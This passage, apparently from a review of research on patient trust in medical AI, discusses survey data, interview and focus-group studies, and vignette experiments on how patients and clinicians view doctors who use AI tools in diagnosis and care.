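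Only 16% of respondents said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said that none had and 46% did not know. Among the 16%, more people had a poor understanding of how the provider had used AI (32%) than understood it very well (22%). Some of the 37% were probably mistaken, since about four in five American hospitals use some form of AI, although not every patient encounters it. Adults with postgraduate degrees were more than twice as likely to know of AI in their care as those with a high school diploma or less (25% against 11%), but just as likely to be unsure.

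People can also overestimate how much AI other patients encounter. When King's College London asked respondents to guess what share of British GPs use AI in clinical decisions, the median guess was 39%, but in a 2025 survey of GPs only 8% reported doing so. Without good information, people are guessing, whether they think they have never encountered medical AI or think it is everywhere.

Many respondents want influence as well as information. In Pew's survey, 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with how much they had. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, concludes that transparency is a question of consent. This goes a little beyond the survey answers, since someone who wants "more say" may want a chance to refuse each tool, a choice of doctor, or a voice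 in what the hospital buys. The British survey was more specific. For each of four possible uses of AI in the NHS, between 58% and 63% wanted the NHS to tell them in advance and let them opt out.

Respondents can say yes to any of this without giving anything up. Pew did not ask whether people would still want to hear about every tool if the explanations took two minutes of a short appointment. King's College London did include a trade-off when it asked about regulation, and 76% wanted official approval of AI tools used in patient care even if it slowed their adoption. A similar question about disclosure would show how strongly people want it, but measuring how disclosure affects their trust takes an experiment.

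### Whether people who trust doctors accept AI more

If patients accept AI because a doctor or hospital they trust vouches for it, people with more trust should be more willing to accept it. The British survey offers some support for this. Among people who were satisfied with how the NHS is run, 48% would be uncomfortable if a GP or other professional used an AI chatbot in a consultation, compared with 62% of those who were dissatisfied. Of the satisfied group, 33% would be comfortable, compared with 22% of the dissatisfied group.

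This evidence is indirect because it concerns satisfaction with the NHS rather than trust in a particular doctor, and because satisfied and dissatisfied people may differ in age, sex or health. Even in the satisfied group, more people were uncomfortable than comfortable, so a good opinion of the NHS is evidently not enough to make most people comfortable with AI in the consulting room.

Pew asked more directly about trust in those who use the tools. It found that 26% of adults had high confidence in doctors' handling of AI in health care, 34% had some, and 25% had little or none. Confidence was much lower in insurers, AI companies and government, with at least half of adults having little or none in each. Some of the trust people place in doctors therefore seems to extend to doctors' use of AI, but it does not always lead people to accept AI in their own care. Since 60% had at least some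 confidence in doctors' handling of AI and 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, at least a fifth of adults must belong to both groups.

Comparisons between racial groups don't fit a simple link between trust in health care and acceptance of AI. In the earlier study of distrust in the health care system, the participants who most distrusted its values were more likely to be Black. In Pew's survey, however, similar shares of Black and white respondents were uncomfortable with AI (57% and 59%). This is weak evidence against a link, because it compares group averages from different surveys. Within each group, more trusting people might still be more accepting of AI.

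People who have used AI are also more likely to accept it. Of the ARISE respondents who had used AI for their own health care, 36.6% put a lot or a great deal of trust in its reading of lab tests and scans, compared with 10.4% of those who had not. College graduates were more likely to favour doctors using AI for second opinions (46.3%) than people without a high school diploma (14.6%). Handler and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance or general health. They note that their survey, taken at one moment, cannot show whether using AI leads people to trust it or trusting it leads them to use it.

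The British figures give reason to doubt that familiarity with chatbots is enough to make people accept their use in consultations. In that survey, 88% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, compared with 46% of people aged 65 and over, but the younger group was more uncomfortable with a professional using one in a consultation (68% against 51%). This is compatible with the ARISE result, because chatbot users could be more accepting than non-users of the same age even though young people as a whole are less accepting than old people. Still, acceptance will not necessarily rise as people who grew up with chatbots replace those who did not.

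A better test would put a questionnaire about the respondent's own doctor, such as the five-item Wake Forest form, in the same survey as the questions about AI. The analysis could then compare people of similar age, education and experience with AI who trust their doctors to different degrees. The survey would also need separate questions about AI that the doctor supervises and AI that works alone. If the trust argument is right, trust in a doctor should matter much more for supervised AI. If people who trust their doctors were equally keen on both, the likelier explanation would be that they are favourable towards everything.

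### Competence or the human touch

The four-step argument depends on AI's lack of goodwill, but surveys suggest that worries about its competence are more common. King's College London asked people to pick the one feeling that best matched their own about the NHS using AI in clinical tasks. The largest group, 39%, chose anxiety about whether it is safe and accurate. Another 24% were concerned that it would make healthcare feel less human, 16% felt reassured that it could help professionals make better decisions, and 12% were excited.

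Evidence that a tool works might reassure the 39% who chose safety and accuracy, if it came from somebody they believed, but it would do little for the 24% who chose healthcare feeling less human. Respondents who had both worries could choose only one. Women were more likely than men to choose safety and accuracy (46% against 31%), but the difference was small for healthcare feeling less human (26% against 22%).

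People's preference for doctors over AI also depends on how well they expect the doctor to perform. For predicting which patients are most at risk of a stroke, 58% of the British respondents would trust a doctor more than AI, but the figure fell to 45% when the question described the doctor as being at the end of a long and busy shift. Tiredness makes mistakes more likely but doesn't make a doctor care less about patients, so the fall looks like a judgement about competence. For psychological therapy, 78% would trust a doctor more and 5% would trust AI more. The stronger preference for doctors here may reflect a stronger wish for a human being, though people may also think that AI is worse at therapy.

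### How physicians use AI and what worries them

American physicians' use of AI seems to have grown much faster than their patients' awareness of it. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (the association's preferred name for AI) covered 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and the average number of uses had risen from 1.1 to 2.3.

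This figure is not comparable with the 16% of patients who knew of AI in their own care, because it counts physicians who use AI to summarise new research, even when no particular patient is involved. Nearly 40% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, an increase of 26 percentage points since 2024. Most current use is in summarising and documentation. The broad definition of use also helps to explain why physicians' use looks so much higher than that of British GPs, 8% of whom used AI in clinical decisions. In the same survey, 28% of GPs used AI in some part of their clinical work, including administration.

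More than three-quarters of the American physicians thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. They expected the greatest benefits in diagnosis and efficiency, and seven in ten saw a chance to automate tasks that contribute to burnout. But 40% were as concerned as they were excited. Their greatest concerns were patient privacy and the patient-physician relationship, the two areas where the public also expected AI to do the most damage.

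Physicians and patients may mean different things by a worse relationship. A patient may fear that the doctor will stop listening, while a physician may fear that patients will question more advice or that an employer will fill any time saved with extra appointments. The survey shows that physicians share the public's unease, but not that they expect patients to trust them less. Among the physicians, 88% were also at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and those with less than ten years in practice worried more. Losing those skills would weaken the human check that Gallup's respondents made a condition of their comfort.

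When asked what would help bring more AI into practice, physicians gave the highest ratings to validation of its safety and efficacy, which 88% called important, and assurances about data privacy, which 86% called important. Both factors concern whether the tools and their makers deserve trust. Each could also help patients indirectly, because a physician who has seen good evidence for a tool has better grounds for vouching for it.

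Physicians interested in AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, so 80% could be too high. That bias is less likely to explain the rise since 2023, unless it has grown. Like Pew's figure for patients, the 80% figure also depends on people knowing what counts as AI, and a physician may not think of the risk program in a hospital's records system as AI.

### What clinicians believe about their patients

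Clinicians appear to underestimate how willing patients are to accept AI. Vaidya reports that patients in Gallup's survey were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that patients were also more comfortable with such decisions than doctors were. Clinicians may therefore be assuming that patients share their caution.

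The gap may also arise because clinicians hear mainly from objectors, since patients who dislike a tool are more likely to mention it than those who don't mind it. Or clinicians asked about "patients" may picture the people in their waiting room, who are older and sicker than a national sample of adults, and may be right about them. To measure the gap well, researchers would have to ask clinicians to predict their own patients' answers, then ask those patients the same question. Both versions would have to say that the clinician can override the tool, because that condition changes the public's answers so much.

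The gap matters because clinicians and health systems decide whether to use most of these tools. A doctor who wrongly believes that patients would object might leave a useful program switched off, which would slow adoption even though the patients didn't distrust the program. Or the doctor might use it without telling patients, to avoid worrying them. Many people want to be told, so patients who found out later might object more to not having been told than to the use of the program.

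Overstating the public's acceptance of AI would also be harmful. Gallup's respondents accepted AI decisions that a clinician can overrule, so a hospital that cited the result to support unsupervised software would be misusing it. Pew found that very few people want AI to make diagnoses or insurance decisions alone.

### Stated attitudes and actual behaviour

How people say they would feel is only a rough guide to what they will do. In a King's College London survey, 8% of respondents said a GP or other professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them. Of these, 54% had been comfortable with it and 28% uncomfortable. Among the other respondents, who had to imagine it, 24% said they would be comfortable and 55% uncomfortable.

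One explanation is that patients find AI in a consultation less alarming once they have experienced it. They can see the doctor weigh up the answer, and a familiar doctor may make the software seem less strange. Selection could also explain the difference, because professionals may use chatbots openly only with patients they expect not to mind, and people who like AI may be more likely to notice or remember its use. The experienced group was small, at 171 people, but the resulting margin of error of roughly seven or eight points either way is too small to account for a difference of 30 points.

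Behaviour and attitudes can differ within a single survey. In Ohio State's 2026 poll, 42% of adults were open to AI in their care, but 51% had used it to help make important health decisions without consulting a professional. So at least 9% had used AI this way without being open to it in their care. This may be consistent, because people can ignore a chatbot's answer but may not be able to control their doctor's use of AI or even know about it.

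The breathless woman from the earlier example could truthfully tell Pew that she would be uncomfortable if her doctor used AI for diagnosis, and that she did not think any doctor had. But a program had already prompted her blood test, which she agreed to because her doctor recommended it. Her stated discomfort concerned a situation she had never knowingly faced, and it would not have helped anyone predict whether she would have the test.

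National samples may also miss some of the least trusting people. In Pew's June survey, 86% of invited panel members responded, but the response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, according to the report's *Methodology* (2026). Weighting can correct for having too few young or poor respondents, but not for missing people who ignored the invitation because they distrust institutions.

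Suppose, for illustration, that very distrustful people are 20% of the population but 10% of respondents, and that 80% of them are uncomfortable with AI, compared with 58% of everyone else. The survey would find about 60% uncomfortable, when the true figure is about 62%. This error of about 2 points is slightly larger than Pew's margin of error of 1.8 points, but far too small to explain the differences between Pew, Ohio State and Gallup.

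The share of American hospitals using generative AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Ohio State's polls recorded a ten-point fall in openness to AI between 2024 and January 2026. Adoption in hospitals was not following public attitudes. Those attitudes might have more influence if patients knew which tools their hospitals used and could refuse them. Pollsters could learn more about that by asking about recent choices instead of feelings. For instance, they could ask patients whether a doctor had requested permission to use an ambient scribe and whether they had agreed.

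## Interviews and focus groups with patients and clinicians

A patient who tells a pollster that she would be uncomfortable with AI in her care might fear a wrong diagnosis, a distracted doctor or a data leak. In interviews and focus groups, researchers can ask her why she is uncomfortable, what would change her mind and what trade-offs she would accept.

Interviews and focus groups cannot show how common a view is, because the participants are few and volunteer to take part. Counting how often a theme appears across studies doesn't solve this. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (2026), a review of research on public perceptions, found accuracy and usefulness as a theme in 10 studies and loss of human connection in 6. These counts don't measure how many people held each view, and they depend on what the researchers asked. People can also be wrong about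 their own reasons. A man who says he accepted AI because he trusts his doctor may have accepted it because he was frightened and wanted the test over with.

### The main studies

Two of the studies concern prostate cancer. Koshmanova and colleagues asked patients and physicians in Belgium about a planned AI program that would help decide who needs a biopsy (*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 2026). Berger and colleagues interviewed Norwegian men whose own diagnosis had involved AI (*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, 2025).

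*Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord et al., 2025) studied software that two English hospitals had tried for reading stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart under strain. *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Duong, Plage et al., JAMA Network Open, 2026) asked Australians to react to invented scenarios. *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* (Weir, Stroud et al., 2025) interviewed American physicians about mental health care. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026) compared the views of four groups.

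| Study | Setting | Participants | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koshmanova and colleagues | University hospital in Liège, Belgium | 51 patients surveyed; 16 patients and 11 physicians interviewed | Questionnaire, then focus groups and interviews | A planned program |
| Berger and colleagues | Norway | 18 patients | Interviews | A program used in their own diagnosis |
| Baillie and colleagues | Two NHS hospitals, England | 9 patients, 16 clinicians, 5 developers | Interviews | Software on trial at the hospitals |
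| Duong and colleagues | Queensland, Australia | 34 adults who had recently received care | Two workshops | Invented scenarios |
| Weir and colleagues | One academic health system, US | 21 psychiatrists, 21 family physicians | Interviews | Invented cases |
| Pruski and colleagues | Wales | 6 health professionals, 6 members of the public, 5 school students, 4 retirees | Four focus groups | AI in healthcare generally |

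### The doctor as guarantor

One man in Liège said of his physician's use of AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." He said he trusted the physician, and that he never asks a plumber about tools either. A Norwegian patient, whom Berger and colleagues call Ottar, said that trust in AI "really comes down to trust in the person". Ottar felt he had no basis for questioning the experts, so it was enough for him if they had experience with the program and trusted it. Arrow's account of why patients rely on trust would predict this attitude.

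The Norwegian men accepted AI but wanted a doctor to check the result and take responsibility for it. One of them, Johan, would treat a diagnosis made by AI alone as a suggestion. Another, William, would believe in AI more if somebody he trusted recommended it and gave reasons. The men could imagine AI working unsupervised on something low-risk such as a broken bone, but not on cancer.

Patients in both prostate cancer studies also found a physician's mistake easier to accept than a mistake by AI. Some of the Norwegian men said that everybody makes mistakes, and one said that nobody would be to blame if a machine made the mistake. A school student in Wales thought AI errors were worse because people expect AI to be all-knowing. That objection might fade as people learned how often the software errs, but the objection about blame would remain however accurate the software became. The objection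 about blame is closer to Hatherley's point that people cannot hold software responsible.

Physicians in Liège agreed that they were responsible, but some disliked answering for software whose design they did not control. One radiologist argued that the software was not worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and take responsibility, and that it would be better if developers took responsibility. Health professionals in Wales also worried about their personal liability, and said they had received little training or guidance. Keeping clinicians responsible, which makes AI acceptable to patients, can therefore make it less attractive to the people who decide whether to use it.

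### Time and attention

Patients worried that AI would replace human contact. Most of the English heart patients had felt anxious about their test and valued the staff's support during it. In the Liège survey, 28 patients were unsure about having AI in their own diagnosis or did not want it. About half of them rated loss of human connection as a high concern, more than for any other concern.

Some people hoped instead that AI would give doctors more time with patients. A member of the public in Wales wanted AI to give family doctors longer than ten minutes with each patient. One of the American psychiatrists thought help with diagnosis might leave more time to build a relationship.

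Clinicians who had used AI were less hopeful. A Belgian radiologist said that radiologists looked at scans just as they had before, so the software saved them no time. In one of the English hospitals, patients normally had the test and heard the result in a single visit, but the software's report took 20 minutes or more to arrive. The software also rejected unclear images, so staff spent longer getting good ones and patients stayed longer on dobutamine, the drug used in the test. Patients found the drug uncomfortable and sometimes frightening, and clinicians were concerned about side effects. These complaints are about image-reading tools, and the English interviews date from 2023, so they offer little evidence about ambient scribes.

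In mental health care, physicians worried that AI might replace the conversation. One psychiatrist told Weir and colleagues that people benefit from seeing a psychiatrist because they feel heard, and doubted that they would feel this if an algorithm chose the treatment. Another described a patient who comes to prefer a chatbot and stops seeing the psychologist, so nobody notices when the patient gets worse. A third saw an advantage in chatbots, because they would keep patients and therapists from projecting feelings from other relationships onto each other.

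### Being treated as data

Some patients fear that a program will assess them from an incomplete record. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 qualitative studies covering 528 patients. Patients doubted that software could account for everything that makes each person's illness different, such as exercise or a second disease. One patient, whose medical chart contained several serious errors, worried about AI learning from charts like that one. Another wanted to see what a program had recorded so they could correct it.

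Clinicians had similar doubts. The English heart specialists based a diagnosis on the scan, the patient's history and their observations of the patient during the test, while the software used only images and measurements. One specialist feared that the software might therefore underestimate some patients' risk. A Belgian radiologist objected that the software always gives an answer and never reports that it can't determine one.

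Better design could address part of this objection. The program planned in Liège would combine scans with blood tests and medical history, and developers can build software that reports how uncertain its results are. But a urologist there also said that a patient's psychology belongs to "the human domain", and more data may not satisfy a patient who wants the doctor to know her as a person.

Being treated as data also appealed to some people. A student in Wales expected AI to be more objective than a clinician because it would have no gender bias. Others in the Welsh groups replied that software can learn bias from past care. A health professional acknowledged that clinicians have their own biases and wanted AI to offer a second perspective.

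### Privacy, and how ill the patient is

A doctor's assurance is less reliable on privacy, because the doctor does not control what a software company does with the data. Clinicians at one of the English hospitals said that very few patients had refused to join the software trial, and that those who refused were worried about their data. Some remained worried even after staff explained that the hospital would remove patients' names from the scans before sending them away.

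Trust depended largely on who held the data. A retired woman in Wales said she would trust the NHS but not large corporations. Other Welsh participants, including health professionals, trusted companies more than the NHS to innovate, because they thought companies could pay more and attract better staff. One of them worried less about software from a British company than from an American one.

Duong and colleagues examined whether such concerns depend on the kind of care. They used two pairs of scenarios, one about long-term care and the other about short-term care. The second scenario in each pair was less clear about openness, the use of data and which organisations were involved. For each scenario, participants placed themselves on a grid by how much they trusted the use of AI and how much benefit they saw in it, each from 0 to 7.

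| Scenario | Average trust | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care, clearer version | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Long-term care, less clear version | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Short-term care, clearer version | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Short-term care, less clear version | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Trust fell in long-term care when the arrangements became less clear, but in short-term care it did not fall, and the perceived benefit rose. Duong and colleagues suggest that people who need urgent treatment care most about speed and results, while people in long-term care have time to think about data and their relationship with the doctor. The discussions support this explanation. One participant, for example, said that an ill person would agree to any use of their data because they just want to feel better.

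The scores are weaker evidence than the discussions. Vagueness alone is unlikely to make a tool seem more useful, so the second short-term scenario probably also changed what the AI did for the patient. The discussion groups all considered the scenarios in the same order, so earlier ones may have influenced reactions to later ones. If the explanation is right, a patient's consent in an emergency is poor evidence that they would accept the same tool in a routine appointment.

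### Control, and explaining a tool the doctor doesn't fully understand

Two other patients in Liège took a different view from the man who compared his physician to a plumber. One, a man in the same focus group, thought patients must know about AI so that they can take it into account when deciding on an intervention. The other, interviewed separately, wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion. The English patients were divided in much the same way. In Queensland, most participants wanted clinicians to tell them about the AI, but some would accept an explanation from somebody else if it left the clinician more time for their care.

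Physicians in Liège were also split on whether to mention AI to patients. Some thought respect for patients' autonomy required it. A urologist said that physicians generally give patients the main line of reasoning and leave out discussions that might unsettle them, and a radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make reports confusing. Several warned that software designed to miss as few cancers as possible also marks many harmless areas, and that a patient who sees those marks may become anxious or have unnecessary tests.

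The American physicians generally favoured being open about AI, but wanted to decide how and when to tell patients. Some would avoid the words "artificial intelligence" with a patient who had a history of paranoia. Others would wait until they knew the patient well. This may be kind, but it lets physicians control information that some patients want in order to make their own decisions. A health professional in Wales saw no need for consent if the clinician makes the decision, because clinicians don't usually cite all their sources.

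Clinicians who want to explain AI may not understand it well. Of the 11 physicians in Liège, 7 had used AI in practice, but only 3 rated their technical knowledge of it as good or excellent. One of the English developers said explaining how the software reached each decision would take too long.

A family physician interviewed by Weir and colleagues suggested telling the patient what the program recommends, whether the physician agrees, and why. Physicians can do this without knowing how the program works, because they are explaining their own judgement. This would probably satisfy Ottar, who wanted doctors to explain AI in language he understood rather than give him technical details, but it would not satisfy patients who want to know where the program's information comes from, as several in Liège did.

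In Wales, health professionals were willing to use black-box programs if they could control what went in and what came out, but one member of the public said that healthcare "should never go there". This difference may arise because professionals, unlike patients, can compare a program's output with their own experience. But many clinicians want explanations too. In the survey for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust.

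### Lost skill and conflicting diagnoses

The English patients were much more worried than the clinicians or developers that staff would rely too heavily on AI. A few asked whether doctors would lose the ability to diagnose without it, and what would happen if a cyber-attack shut it down. The clinicians worried mainly about inexperienced colleagues, who might accept a result without question. In Liège, an experienced radiologist doubted that young radiologists who learn with software know as much as those who learned without it. A Welsh health professional was unusual in fearing for their own ability to think critically.

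If these worries are justified, patients' trust could continue after doctors lose the skill it depends on. A patient who accepts AI because her doctor checks it cannot tell when the doctor is no longer able to do so.

Patients and clinicians also disagreed about where AI would be most useful. Patients in Liège expected it to help with complex cases. Physicians also saw potential value in uncertain cases, but had the least confidence in the software's answers there.

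The English clinicians were confident that they read scans better than the software did. They described several patients whose scans the software had classified as normal or low-risk, but who were found on further testing to have significant heart disease. One clinician said the software had never found disease that staff had missed. This comparison is biased towards the clinicians because they acted on their own readings. A patient whose scan only the software had marked as abnormal was less likely to have the further test that could have confirmed disease.

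One patient raised the opposite case, asking whether AI should be able to overrule a professional who is not very good at the job, or force a review by someone else. None of the clinicians quoted by Baillie and colleagues suggested this. A patient who thinks this way wants AI partly as a check on the doctor, so the doctor's approval cannot be his only reason for accepting AI.

### Whether trust in a doctor helps adoption

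If trust in a doctor makes some patients indifferent to the doctor's tools, it can help the adoption of AI as well as limit it. A hospital whose patients think like Ottar does not have to persuade them to accept each new program that a doctor supervises, but they would resist one that worked without a doctor.

Hou and colleagues also found that patients would accept AI when their medical team recommended it. They had high confidence in the broader theme of trust and accountability, which includes this finding, but the support for the finding itself is weaker than that suggests. The only quotation they give for it is from a patient who was reassured by how long a clinic had been working with heart pumps. The Norwegian study is also one of the 25 in their review, so the two are not independent.

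Another explanation is that some people are trusting in general, and would accept both doctors and AI. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026), about a program to help rule out heart disease, 6 of 20 patients trusted scientific innovations and data-driven models in general, so they might accept AI whoever their doctor was.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from one participant in Wales, who fully trusted the surgeons at a specialist hospital and would happily be a "guinea pig" for AI there, but did not trust the local health board. A generally trusting character cannot explain that difference. However, this is only one person's prediction of their own behaviour, and it mixes trust in particular surgeons with trust in the hospital.

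The Liège survey suggests that trust in healthcare institutions is often not enough to make patients want AI used in their own diagnosis. Most of the 51 patients trusted these institutions and thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 23 wanted it used in theirs, while 23 were unsure and 5 did not want it. The survey measured trust in institutions, so these patients might have responded differently to a recommendation from their own physician.

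The doctor's doubts can also spread to patients. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) would not fully trust a program until it had proved safe "in our patients and in our hospital". The English clinicians had tried the software and were unconvinced. Patients who follow their doctor's opinion would presumably reject a tool the doctor distrusts, even a good one, and accept a poor tool the doctor likes, so their trust would match the tool's quality only if the doctor's did.

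Using AI can also put trust in the doctor at risk. Alexander, a Norwegian patient, said his trust in the healthcare system would suffer if a doctor dismissed an AI warning and declared him healthy, and he then developed cancer over the following year. A patient who might otherwise have seen the missed cancer as an understandable human error can ask why the doctor ignored the warning.

### Who is missing

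Most of these studies recruited people who were likely to trust doctors. The Norwegian men all had low-risk cancer and had agreed to the use of AI in their diagnosis. Several had little idea of what AI was or how the hospital had used it, which makes it harder to interpret what they said about trusting it. In England, eight of the nine patients had joined the software trial, so the interviews left out those who had refused over concerns about their data. In Liège, physicians and nurses invited patients to take part, and a urologist telephoned some of them, so a man who distrusted his urologist would have had little reason to agree.

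The Welsh researchers tried to recruit more widely by advertising at a centre for migrants and refugees, but nobody there volunteered. Most of the members of the public they recruited had worked for the NHS in non-clinical jobs, and three of the four retirees had worked in healthcare. At least 9 of the 34 participants in the Queensland workshops had disabilities, but everyone had to communicate in English. Of the 25 studies that Hou and colleagues reviewed, 23 came from Europe, North America or Australia.

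One British study in that review interviewed seven patients from underserved Bangladeshi communities about an AI tool that translates and checks symptoms. The other studies mostly missed such patients. Those interviewed valued being able to raise sensitive matters without shame and bypass staff they saw as biased. One 28-year-old man recalled a time when he had not wanted to speak to anyone, and said he would have used the tool first. If many people who avoid doctors feel the same way, studies that recruit through clinics will overestimate how much patients need a doctor to vouch for AI.

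## Experiments on how patients judge a doctor who uses AI

Patients like Ottar accept AI because they trust the doctor who uses it. But learning that a doctor uses AI might make patients trust the doctor less. Researchers mostly test this with vignette experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of a scenario and compare their ratings. One group might read about a doctor who diagnoses an illness alone, and another about a doctor who makes the same diagnosis with software. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in average ratings must come from the wording. The main weakness is that participants are not ill and are rating a fictional doctor.

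### Early experiments with computer aids

Doctors who used computers got lower ratings in such experiments long before ChatGPT. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in a deep vein. The students read about a doctor who used no software, unspecified decision-support software, or decision-support software developed at a prestigious medical centre. Later experiments involved 74 patients in a clinic waiting room and 131 medical students, some of whom read about a doctor who overrode the software. In all four experiments, participants rated the doctor who used no software highest for diagnostic ability.

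Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested whether a doctor who seeks any kind of help seems less capable by including one who asked an expert colleague for advice. Participants rated the unaided doctor above the one who used a computer, but not significantly above the one who asked a colleague. The penalty therefore seems specific to software. It was larger among people who believe that their health depends mainly on their own actions.

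More recent results are less consistent. The Dutch experiment *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* collected data from 398 current and former hospital patients in April 2019. Some imagined being the parents of a premature baby with possible sepsis, and others imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. Trust in the doctor was not significantly lower in either case when the doctor used AI. But each group in the baby's case had only about 90 people, so the margin of error for d (the standardised difference) was about ±0.3, and the experiment could have missed a small drop in trust. Women in that case rated the doctor who used AI as less competent and less honest. But the experiment tested for differences by five characteristics in each case, so one or two could have appeared by chance.

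Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a GP about stomach pain and constipation. The GP consulted an NHS-approved program, which recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. When the test was non-invasive, participants were about 20 points more satisfied, on a scale from 0 to 100, if the GP followed the recommendation. This may be only because they were glad to get the test. The GP used the program in every version of the scenario, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have preferred a GP who did not use it. However, 60% thought doctors should use such programs frequently or always.

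### Whether accuracy can outweigh resistance to AI

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) mostly studied AI that replaces a doctor. People were less willing to use care from AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. Longoni and colleagues attributed much of this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI cannot account for what is unusual about a particular patient. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision, which is hard to reconcile with the penalty that Arkes and colleagues found.

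Researchers have disagreed about how strong the resistance is. In three of the experiments, participants compared two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference. When a human and an AI were equally accurate, people preferred the human. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that people in all three experiments preferred the AI when it was better. For skin cancer screening, the average preference for the AI was 4.64 when it was slightly more accurate and 5.97 when it was much more accurate. Longoni and colleagues had interpreted the results as resistance because people favoured a better human even more strongly than a better AI.

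Longoni and colleagues replied that people weigh their dislike of AI against other considerations. On that reading, the two sides largely agree that people prefer a human if everything else is equal, but that a large enough advantage in accuracy can change their choice.

*Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports 2,675 responses to a choice between a human specialist and a clinic that used AI for diagnosis, with extra respondents from minority groups. After weighting to match the American population, 52.9% chose the human and 47.1% the AI clinic. If the patient's primary care doctor explained that the AI had proven more accurate, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%. Starting from an even split, that would raise the AI clinic's share to about 60%.

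This fits the prediction that patients accept AI when a doctor vouches for it, although the doctor's explanation combined an endorsement with a fact about accuracy. The near-even split is harder to reconcile with the claim that trust limits AI to roles under a doctor, but participants did not have to go to the clinic they chose.

### A family doctor who advertises AI

*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025) is the clearest recent test of whether AI use lowers opinions of the doctor. In January 2025, 1,276 American adults saw fictitious advertisements for family doctors, like those on social media or billboards. One group saw no mention of AI. The other three groups read that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, respectively. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5. The table shows average ratings and,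 in brackets, d for the difference from the advertisement that didn't mention AI.

| Rating | No mention of AI | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 (0.16) | 3.66 (0.22) | 3.58 (0.30) |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 (0.26) | 3.62 (0.30) | 3.61 (0.32) |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 (0.28) | 3.82 (0.22) | 3.72 (0.34) |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 (0.28) | 3.16 (0.40) | 3.15 (0.41) |

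All twelve differences were statistically significant but fairly small. If one person were picked at random from each of two groups that differ by a d of 0.3, the person who saw no mention of AI would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Even the doctor who used AI for treatment scored above the middle of the scale on every measure.

The most surprising result is that participants thought a doctor who used AI for administrative work was less competent and less empathetic. Such software handles paperwork and does not diagnose anyone, and Topol hopes it will give doctors more time to be kind. The ratings for the three uses of AI did not differ significantly, so participants may have reacted to the word "AI" more than to what the doctor did with it.

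Participants may also have reacted to the advertising. A doctor who promotes AI on a billboard may seem more interested in technology or saving money than in patients. An advertisement for a doctor with other new equipment, such as a portable ultrasound scanner, would have helped to separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of doctors who advertise new equipment.

### A doctor who uses ChatGPT

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a much larger penalty. In June 2024, they asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. The control group read nothing about AI. The other three groups read that Doctor M used AI, "such as ChatGPT", either not at all, moderately or extensively when evaluating symptoms and choosing treatments. Participants rated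 their intention to seek help from Doctor M on a five-point scale, which Chen and Cui converted to run from 0 to 1.

| What participants read | Intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Doctor M does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.50 |
| Doctor M uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Doctor M uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

Chen and Cui's main analysis combined the first two groups and compared them with the last two, which gave a standardised regression coefficient of −0.45. This coefficient is on a different scale from d. With two groups of similar size, it corresponds to a d of about 1, which is larger than the largest effects on willingness to book in the advertising experiment.

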